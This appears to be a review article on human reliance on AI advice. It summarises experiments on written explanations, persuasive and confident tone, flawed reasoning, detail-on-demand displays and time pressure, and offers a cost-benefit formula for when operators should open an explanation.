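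Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, so readers could find the errors without outside knowledge. In one, the answer was that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, but the explanation gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones.

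This gives some support to the checking account, since at least a few readers seem to have noticed the contradictions. But the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and with only three questions, the wrong answers may have been less believable. The explanations also did not reliably expose mistakes, since people accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved seven times in ten.

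### Longer explanations

Length alone can make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. In the experiment on length, 179 people each rated 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. Between 37% and 50% of the answers in the pool were wrong, depending on the model and the type of question.

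The answers came in three lengths. The shortest was a statement with no explanation, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and was typically nine words long. Short explanations had a median length of 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115. The researchers also varied the opening phrase so that the model sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a person who read long explanations would rate the right one higher 54% of the time, compared with 57% when the answers had no explanation and 50% for guessing. There was moderate evidence of no real difference between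 long explanations and none on this measure.

These figures are low partly because the opening phrase did not depend on the model's actual confidence, so it misled people about as often as it helped. In a separate experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people the models' ordinary explanations, without any added phrase. These participants did slightly better, separating right from wrong answers 59% to 60% of the time, but the models' internal probabilities did so 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers could not get from the text.

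The researchers then looked only at responses where the opening phrase matched the model's internal probability. In this subset, people told right answers from wrong ones better than those who had read the ordinary explanations. The helpful phrase was only a few words long, so it would fit in a short cue. But when people also had to answer the exam questions themselves, matching the phrase to the model's confidence did not make their answers more accurate. Most had little knowledge of the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't tell them what the right one was.

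### Persuasive writing

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should increase agreement further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether people earned above a certain amount. They saw predictions by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. One group saw only the predictions, while the other groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

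People followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with a neutral paragraph of reasons than when they saw the prediction alone. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The rate dropped back with extremely persuasive explanations, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off.

In the study by Marusich and colleagues, accuracy did not differ measurably between the four groups. The AI was usually right, so following it more often should have improved accuracy. But acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. This finding was exploratory. If it holds up, the written reasoning made people more inclined to accept the AI's predictions and slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Following the AI more often did help in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where explanations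 raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and left rejection of wrong advice about the same.

Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, unlike in most of the experiments discussed here. They had 20 cases plus six for practice, so they had some chance to notice that a good explanation did not guarantee a good prediction. There is no sign that they learned to discount fluent text, but 26 cases may be too few for operators to learn this.

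The extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower. The researchers started timing only once the full text was on the screen, so an operator in a hurry would also lose the time the text takes to appear.

### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

An explanation can also contain a flaw while the advice looks reasonable. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied whether people notice such flaws. They showed 800 online workers one case each: a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out a step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict.

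| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

People can evidently check reasoning when asked to. They found about two thirds of the contradictions and invented claims, and agreed less with the verdicts that followed. They were much worse at noticing missing steps. In most of those cases they saw nothing wrong, and their agreement hardly fell. Some of these may not have been real oversights, since readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

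Missing steps are probably the more important problem in practice, because they are the flaw readers are least likely to catch and will meet most often. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six AI models and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts, more than either of the other flaws. The detection rates may also be too high for real work, where nobody prompts the operator to look for an error before deciding.

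People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning, averaging 4.08 against 4.21. Those who spotted it averaged 3.30. Missing the flaw may have raised agreement, or people may look less hard for errors in an argument whose conclusion they already like. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) supports the second explanation, since its participants spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when the suggestion confirmed their own first choice. Wrong advice that matches the operator's own mistake may therefore get the least scrutiny.

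Park and colleagues also changed the tone by adding words such as "possibly" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system stayed about the same.

The drop may have come partly from a confident tone making people less willing to report errors of any kind, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they missed ten more flaws in every hundred. The averages are about what one would expect if they include the sound texts, where any reported error was a false alarm. The effect was largest for missing steps, though, which suggests that the tone did hide some real flaws. The study can't show whether tone made people accept more wrong verdicts in particular, because its main results combine right and wrong verdicts.

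### Brief against extensive reasoning

Shortening AI explanations may make people less likely to over-rely on a system but more likely to trust it too little. In a small exploratory study of explanations for diagnoses, Bussone and colleagues (2015) found that fuller explanations increased clinicians' trust but also led to over-reliance, while more selective explanations made clinicians doubt the system and rely too much on themselves.

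A much larger experiment found that shortening the text made little difference. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates. For each candidate, they made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision, whether initial or final.

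For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same information, a rating from one to five for education and another for experience. For the last 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns from meeting someone. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. Personality fit carried more weight than either education or experience in the formula that determined who should be hired, so participants now had good reason to overrule the AI.

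One group saw no reasoning, one saw a brief version and one saw an extensive version. The researchers started with the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was too long to use. For the extensive version, they had a language model rewrite it as three paragraphs, each giving a different reason for the decision. For the brief version, they told the model to extract the first line of reasoning that was sufficient for the decision, mostly by cutting. In their example, the brief version is the first paragraph of the extensive one plus the same closing sentence, about 60 words instead of 175.

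| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement, with extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Drop in agreement (points) | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups agreed with the AI less and became more accurate once they had the extra rating. But people who saw reasoning overruled the AI's recommendation in about 18% of cases, compared with 23% in the group without reasoning. One paragraph of reasoning had nearly the same effect on agreement as three.

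The accuracy gains suggest over-reliance, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The agreement figures don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. The gain is also measured from the first half of the task to the second, and reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when relying on the AI made sense. The smaller gain with reasoning may therefore partly reflect a higher starting point. Even so, people who had just learned that the AI was missing the most important fact should not have become more inclined to follow it because it explained itself.

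This experiment is also limited in what it can show about full reasoning, because neither group saw a case against the verdict. Raw reasoning from a language model often includes doubts, dead ends and changes of direction, which might warn a reader. Under the experiment's instructions, the brief version had to exclude anything that left the decision in doubt, and the extensive version had to give reasons that supported it. The experiment therefore compared one argument for a verdict with three arguments for the same verdict.

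The experiment also had no time pressure. Instead, participants had to wait through a five-second countdown before they could choose, and text appeared at 20 words per second. The group without reasoning saw an "AI is thinking" message for as long as the brief text took to appear. The results give no accuracy-based reason to prefer extensive text, and the brief version is quicker to read. But the results don't show what happens when an operator has too little time to read either version.

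### Raw reasoning, summaries and counterarguments

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested both a model's raw reasoning and a summary of it, so it comes closer to comparing the two layers of a real display. In the study, 125 high school graduates judged answers to eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of the five groups of 25 saw a different display.

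| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the raw reasoning accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. That looks more like an improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that raw reasoning makes people accept more answers regardless of whether they are right. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so gaps of up to about 14 points could easily be due to chance, and the increase for right answers is barely larger than that. The table doesn't show that summaries protect people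 from wrong answers better than the raw reasoning does.

Readers found the raw reasoning helpful for only 56.5% of the answers, the lowest figure for any of the four explanations. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. Confused reasoning may have been a sign that something was wrong. With summaries, readers' judgements were about equally accurate whether or not they found the summary helpful (57% and 58%), so a summary might remove the confusion that would have warned them. The numbers are too small to be sure.

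People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they read arguments both for and against the answer, and they still accepted more right answers than they did with no explanation. The checking account predicts this pattern, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Adding arguments against the answer is more promising than shortening the explanation, because it gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer as well as reasons to believe it. But arguments on both sides take longer to read than a one-sided explanation of the same quality.

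### Written reasons against a probability

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the text that follows it. In their first study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's choice, then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage.

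The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's choice, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's choice, and 3.81 after the explanation. The improvement in their answers came from seeing the AI's choice, and the explanation only raised their confidence.

In their second study, the researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20 to compare different displays. One group had no AI. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. One group saw a written explanation next to the AI's choice, and another saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer. The researchers measured how often students recovered from wrong advice, which meant both rejecting it and finding the right answer. Each puzzle had eight options, so recovering was harder than just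 rejecting the advice, and recovery rates are not comparable with correct rejection rates in yes-or-no tasks.

| | Right advice accepted | Recovery from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

The two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and the difference was not statistically significant. Out of ten puzzles, the average student with written explanations solved about 5.1 by following correct advice and 0.6 by recovering from wrong advice, compared with 4.5 and 1.5 for the average student with probabilities. Students with explanations gained more from correct advice, which almost made up for the errors they failed to correct.

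If the same rates applied to an AI that was right 90% of the time, written explanations would lead to higher accuracy than probabilities, 77% compared with 72%. The two displays would lead to equal accuracy if the AI were right about 72% of the time. But people shown probabilities would still correct more than twice as many of the AI's errors, which matters more where errors can do serious harm.

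These figures are only suggestive. The difference in recovery just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the two groups saw advice from different AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied the probabilities. Some of the difference could have arisen because one model's mistakes were easier to spot.

A third study by Cohen and colleagues found the opposite. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again wrong on four of the ten.

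| | Right advice accepted | Recovery from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this experiment, the students with AI-written explanations did best on both right and wrong advice, and were more accurate than the AI itself, which scored 60%. A shift in bias toward accepting or rejecting advice can't improve both. This is the clearest evidence of these experiments that explanations help people check advice, though the experiment had only 20 students per group and needs repeating. The students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

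One plausible reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check whether each step of the explanation follows from the passage. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate sentences about shapes and positions back into an image, and the trivia questions used by Kim and colleagues depended on facts that most participants did not know. Probabilities were also less useful in the LSAT study, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to wrong answers.

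Cohen and colleagues could not separate these causes, since the two tasks differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities. The expert-written explanations complicate the question further, because they helped much less than the AI's own text even though they dealt with the same kind of verbal argument and students could check them against the same passages.

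## When operators open the detail

In most of the experiments on written reasoning, the text was on the screen whether people wanted it or not. Many aids used in practice show a short cue and let the operator press a button to see the reasoning. Operators may leave the reasoning closed most of the time, and then it can neither help nor mislead them.

### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong advice without checking it are weighing effort against the risk of error, even if they look lazy or too trusting. Accepting the advice takes no effort but is sometimes a mistake. Solving the problem alone or checking the aid's explanation is safer but takes time and thought. People choose whichever seems more worthwhile, usually without consciously working it out.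 If this is right, an explanation will reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

The researchers tested this with 731 online workers, who had to pick the one true exit of a maze from four candidates. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some of them also saw the AI's route. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

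| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted route | 340 | Highlighting reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
| Route highlighted on the maze or written out ("left, up, right") | 340, half from the first study | More over-reliance with written routes, in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the route made the error | 286, mostly from the first two studies | No over-reliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
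| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| Pay that people would give up to see the route | 76 | They gave up more for routes that were easier to read, and more in harder mazes |

The written routes contained the same information as the highlighted ones, but in an exploratory analysis they were no better than having no explanation. Readers had to trace each word back onto the maze, which was about as much work as solving the maze themselves. In the last study, people gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) per maze for a highlighted route than for a written one.

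These results support the cost-benefit account, though only 15 people saw the blue route. The explanation was always visible in the first four studies, so they show when people use an explanation but not when they would open one. Explanations also work unusually well for mazes, because every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone could see. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task itself.

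Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that written explanations failed in an earlier study that used LSAT questions because they took too much effort to check. But Cohen and colleagues later found that AI-written explanations helped people with such questions, so checking prose doesn't always take too much effort.

### A rule for opening the detail

A simple formula can express the same trade-off for an operator who will accept the advice unless the detail changes their mind. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is right and $L$ the cost of a wrong decision. If the advice is wrong, reading exposes the error with probability $r$. If the advice is right, reading wrongly talks the operator out of it with probability $f$. Opening the detail is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the reading time $t$:

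$$[(1-p)\,r - p f]\,L > t$$

$L$ and $t$ have to be in the same unit. If the unit is seconds, $L$ could be the time it takes to correct a wrong decision.

Suppose a wrong decision wastes 200 seconds, reading takes 10 seconds, and $f$ is 0.02. The table gives the value of reading, before subtracting the 10 seconds of reading time, for text that exposes 40% of errors and for more persuasive text that exposes only 10%.

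| Chance that the advice is right | Value if r = 0.4 | Value if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 s | −2.8 s |
| 80% | 12.8 s | 0.8 s |
| 70% | 21.2 s | 3.2 s |
| 50% | 38.0 s | 8.0 s |

An operator who leaves the detail closed when the advice is 95% likely to be right is making a sensible decision, because reading would save only a fifth of a second on average. At 70%, reading is worth more than twice the time it takes. The break-even point is

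$$p^{*} = \frac{r - t/L}{r + f}$$

which is about 83% when $r$ is 0.4.

The persuasive text is never worth ten seconds in this example, because reading it saves only eight seconds even when the advice is no better than a coin toss. If there are two options and the advice is more likely wrong than right, the operator should reject it by default, and the formula no longer applies.

A confidence figure is also more useful than it seemed in the vehicle task, where accurate labels only shifted people's bias. An accurate figure supplies $p$ in the formula, so operators can use it to decide when to look further, if the detail is good enough to expose errors.

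Operators rarely know $r$ or $f$, though, and can't judge a text's quality before opening it. The formula also treats both kinds of error as equally serious, and it leaves out operators who already doubt the advice but might be reassured by a fluent explanation. The reading time should also account for the harm from neglecting other work, which grows as a deadline approaches.

### Letting operators choose

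In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make better decisions when they can choose how much detail to see. They expected people to study information more carefully if they had asked for it than if they got it automatically.

They used a version of the same vehicle task, with 150 missions and an aid that was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The detailed display added which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, with bar charts of its calculations. When the aid recommended the wrong vehicle, it had left out something that affected the vehicles, such as rain on the route, or had miscalculated its effect. The charts showed the omission or the wrong number, so the detailed display gave students the information they needed to catch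 the error.

Each student completed 50 missions with the basic display, 50 with the detailed display and 50 with a choice between them. In the first experiment, they studied each mission for six seconds without seeing the recommendation, rated its difficulty, chose a display if allowed, and then had up to 24 seconds to decide. In the second, they saw the recommendation from the start, had up to 30 seconds, and could click for more detail at any point.

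| When students could choose | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the detail | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

The students mostly chose the detail when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of missions where they chose it at 5.5 out of 10 on average, and the others at 3.9. In the second, 63% of those who had opened the detail at least once said they had based the choice on difficulty.

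Higher stakes made little difference to how often students chose the detail. The first experiment labelled half of the missions high-risk, and a mistake on one of these cost students more of their bonus. They chose the detail on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the cost-benefit rule, they should have chosen it more often on high-risk missions, because doubling the cost of a wrong decision doubles the value of reading the detail.

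The evidence on stakes is mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger bonus reduced over-reliance, but the larger bonus was fifty times the smaller one. Tatasciore and colleagues also mention an earlier vehicle experiment in which the same kind of penalty led people to check advice more and reject more of the wrong advice.

Having a choice did not improve the students' decisions. In the first experiment, the results were close to those for the detailed display:

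| | Basic display | Detailed display | Student's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Bias c | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

Sensitivity and the rate of rejecting wrong advice did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Students who could choose accepted more correct advice than they did with the basic display, but they also became more inclined to agree with the aid. In the second experiment, acceptance of correct advice again increased, and rejection of wrong advice did not change significantly. Students also trusted the aid more when they could choose than when they had only the basic display.

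Choosing may itself take some effort. Students in the first experiment reported a higher workload after the block with a choice, even though it was half as long as the block without one. The second experiment measured workload after every mission and found no significant difference, so it is unclear whether choosing adds to workload.

One possible reason students didn't benefit is that they opened the detail on the wrong missions. They could judge from a mission's difficulty how likely they were to solve it themselves, but the value of checking depends on how likely the aid is to be wrong. A problem that is hard for a person can be hard for an aid too, but an aid can also miss a simple fact in an easy case.

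Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to conclude from the experiments that the students opened the detail too rarely. The students opened it on harder missions, and some opened it far more than others, so comparing missions with and without it would not be fair. The researchers suggest showing people a measure of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on their own past performance, to help them decide when to open the detail.

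### More detail across six experiments

The detailed display had done better in earlier work by Tatasciore and colleagues, so they pooled the two new experiments with four previous ones and compared only the fixed displays.

| With more detail | Pooled result |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | Higher |
| Rejection of wrong advice | No clear change |
| Sensitivity | Higher |
| Bias | More towards agreeing |
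| Time for a correct decision | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and ratings of usability | Higher |

Sensitivity and bias both changed, which explains how people could get better at telling right advice from wrong without catching more errors. The two changes reinforced each other when the advice was right and roughly cancelled out when it was wrong.

This is a benefit because people rejected good advice less often without accepting bad advice more often. It would be useful in jobs where rejecting good advice has serious consequences. A supervisor whose main task is to stop an aid's rare mistakes would gain very little.

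The shorter decision times are hard to reconcile with the idea that people leave detail closed to save time. If the charts speed up decisions, the reading time in the formula is zero or less, and the charts are worth opening whenever they help more than they harm. Yet students who could choose opened them on only about 41% of missions. They may have expected the charts to take more work than they did.

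Operators may also need practice to benefit from the detail. In the second experiment, the detailed display improved sensitivity and speed compared with the basic one only among students who saw these displays in the last of the three blocks. Opening the detail now and then may not give operators enough practice to read it quickly. That would be a reason to teach them to use it before making it optional, although the experiments did not test this directly.

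### Detail on demand

Letting operators call up detail when they want it has an older name, demand-driven transparency, from *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020). According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people in their study asked for the detail on 68% of trials, decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate.

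An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, in OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), describes such a comparison with 36 students. The students planned surveillance with uninhabited vehicles. An aid proposed two plans, and they had to choose the better one or reject both. One version let them open tabs in any order to see what the aid had perceived, inferred and predicted. The other showed them the same information in a fixed sequence.

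| | Detail on demand | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.0% | 50.6% |
| Average response time | 55.5 | 65.0 |
| Trust rating | 4.04 | 3.66 |

Students with detail on demand took about 15% less time and trusted the aid more. The difference in correct decisions was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The paper doesn't report results separately for right and wrong advice, so it's unclear whether the higher trust was deserved.

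These results look more favourable to choice than those of Tatasciore and colleagues, but mostly because choice was compared with a forced sequence of screens. People who can skip screens will finish sooner than people who have to visit every one. The vehicle experiments compared choice with a display that showed everything at once, so there were no required screens to skip. Neither set of experiments found that choice made decisions more accurate.

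People asked for detail on 68% of trials in one task and 41% in the other, a difference that is harder to explain. The surveillance task was difficult, and even the students with detail on demand were right only 55% of the time. Under the cost-benefit account, people should open the detail more often when they have little hope of solving the problem alone. That may explain the difference, but it is only a guess because the tasks and displays differed in so many ways.

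### How a recommendation changes scrutiny

People may look at the same detail differently if they already have an answer. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the detail from that of the recommendation by giving 142 students 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no extra information about the vehicles, a second saw charts of the aid's final scores, and a third saw the charts and how the aid had calculated the scores. Students had up to 60 seconds per mission, and the recommendation was wrong 17.5% of the time.

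After each choice, students who had seen charts had three seconds to say whether the information in them was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than one mission in 60. The effect may be larger in ordinary work, because these students knew a question about the charts was coming and so had a reason to examine them even when they had a recommendation.

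The workload ratings also suggest that students examined the charts less closely when they had a recommendation. Students who had charts but no recommendation reported more work than students who had neither, but among students who had a recommendation, there was no clear difference between those with charts and those without.

That doesn't mean designers should remove recommendations. Students chose faster with a recommendation, and they chose the right vehicle 89% of the time, compared with 85% without one. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. This result is tentative because a direct test found no significant difference between its benefit with a recommendation and its benefit without one.

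The experiment also shows that the amount of detail doesn't reliably predict how long a decision takes. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average without charts, 19.9 seconds with the final scores, and 15.7 seconds with the scores and calculations. The fullest display was faster than the middle one, probably because its symbols showed where each number came from. If operators rarely open a panel, making it quicker to read may help more than making it shorter.

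### Surprise

An operator often has a view before seeing the aid's advice, and advice that matches it gives little reason to read on. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* measured this with 283 online participants in the student support task. With no deadline, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

When the AI agreed with people, they spent 54% as long on the final answer as when it disagreed. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

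That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the instruction was in the easiest case of the set and the AI had just confirmed everyone's first answer. It mainly shows how people treat an explanation they don't need. The participants were still about as accurate as people who had done the task under supervision in a laboratory.

It is often reasonable for operators to read less when the AI agrees with them. Participants working alone were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the AI would be right about 84% of the time when they agreed and 59% when they disagreed. With the 200-second penalty and the better text from the earlier example, reading would be worth about 9.5 seconds after agreement and 30 seconds after disagreement. An operator who needs ten seconds to read would therefore be right to open the detail only after a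 disagreement.

The calculation changes if the operator and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose people were wrong in half of the cases where the AI was wrong, instead of about a third. The AI would then be right in only 80% of the cases where they agreed, and reading the detail would be worth 13 seconds, enough to justify opening it. An AI trained on past decisions by the same staff could well repeat their mistakes. Operators can't tell from agreement alone whether this is happening, so an employer would need to measure how often both are wrong together.

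Reading the explanation may still not help operators who are surprised by the AI's answer. When people with no experience of AI disagreed with it and saw a text explanation, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases where it was right and 73% where it was wrong. People with experience of AI did better, switching in 51% and 37% of cases. This exploratory analysis didn't formally test the difference, but the figures suggest that the people most convinced by the text could hardly tell good advice from bad.

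Something similar seems to happen outside decision tasks. *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), a study of social media users, reports that they mostly wanted an explanation when a recommendation was irrelevant or unfamiliar. It proposes asking users whether an item is familiar before offering to explain it. Similarly, an operator's console could open the detail automatically when the operator and the AI disagree, but it would first need the operator's own answer.

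### Why people avoid explanations

Operators may also leave an explanation closed because they would rather not know what is in it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with an AI's help. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, the AI in the main experiment classified one of two unemployed borrowers as low-risk and the other as high-risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when they had the option.

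People whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the scores and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations might involve race or gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than people whose pay did not depend on the outcome. The gap nearly disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of demographic ones.

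Participants had a reason to avoid the explanations. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, people were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. Reading an explanation could therefore cost them money or leave them knowingly profiting from discrimination.

An operator who opens the reasoning may have to act on what it contains, for example by delaying a case or reporting a fault. The time-based rule ignores this burden. A manager who rewards staff for speed or for following the aid gives them a reason not to open it.

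A second experiment found a problem unrelated to fairness. Participants saw a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether this gap was the cause. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate.

This fact made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew that if the gap had caused the label, the AI had probably misread the gap. But the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers explained the logic to them, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

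Operators often have private knowledge of this kind. A dispatcher may know that a bridge has reopened while the aid still recommends a detour. The detail would show whether the aid recommended the detour because of the bridge closure, and so whether the dispatcher should ignore the advice. In the formula, private knowledge raises $r$, because the operator can recognise an error that the text alone would not reveal. Chan's result suggests that many people would think they no longer needed to open the detail.

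Records of what operators open, and on which cases, are better evidence of how often they will open explanations than their answers about whether they want them. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) notes that people tend to accept the offer of an explanation because they see no downside.

### Checking the raw data

Operators have long faced the same choice with alarms. An alarm is a very short cue with no reasons given, but operators can sometimes check it against the raw data. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014), Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek found that when half or fewer of the alarms were genuine and people couldn't check them, most people left a substantial number unanswered. Giving people data to check the alarms against greatly reduced this, even when checking took more effort. How much it helped depended on their workload.

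In the alarm studies, checking mainly stopped people from ignoring good warnings, whereas an operator who normally accepts an aid's advice would check to catch bad advice. The studies still suggest that people will put effort into checking if it can settle whether the aid is right. Raw data can often settle this, but an aid's written reasoning may just repeat the mistake behind its advice, so operators have less reason to open it.

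Showing more of an aid's activity can even draw attention away from the raw data. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally positive effect of transparency. But in one experiment, licensed nuclear control-room operators checked system information less and detected fewer process deviations when researchers added displays of what the plant-wide automation was doing. Only four of the 17 experiments used people with relevant expertise, so this result deserves more weight than one result in 17 normally would. If an aid has one button for further detail, it may be safer to link it to the evidence for the case than to an explanation of the aid's own activity.

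## What time pressure changes

The students who could open the detail in the vehicle task had up to 24 or 30 seconds for each decision, and several of the studies of written reasoning set no deadline. Many operators have far less time. But "time pressure" can mean at least three things, each of which affects an operator differently.

A hard deadline gives an operator a fixed amount of time to decide. With four seconds, the operator can't read a paragraph, however useful, and may not have time to check even one fact. They can then only accept the advice, reject it or let the deadline pass.

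Operators who are handling other tasks have enough time to read an explanation, but their attention is divided. A dispatcher, for example, would have to stop listening to the caller to read the aid's reasons. Operators in this position may skim the text and take in only its conclusion, which they already knew from the short cue.

Pressure to perform comes from the consequences an operator faces for a mistake or a slow answer. Operators who fear making a mistake have reason to check more, while those who fear being slow have reason to accept the advice and move on. Experiments often mix these kinds of pressure. A countdown on the screen can make people rush even if nothing happens when it reaches zero.

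### When relying more makes sense

A deadline leaves operators with less evidence of their own, which lowers their sensitivity and changes how much advice they ought to accept. Operators who accept more advice under a deadline are therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad. The table uses the signal detection model to show the best policy for an operator whose sensitivity falls from 1.4 to 0.7 because of a deadline.

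| | d′ = 1.4 | d′ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 61% | 95% |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 80% |

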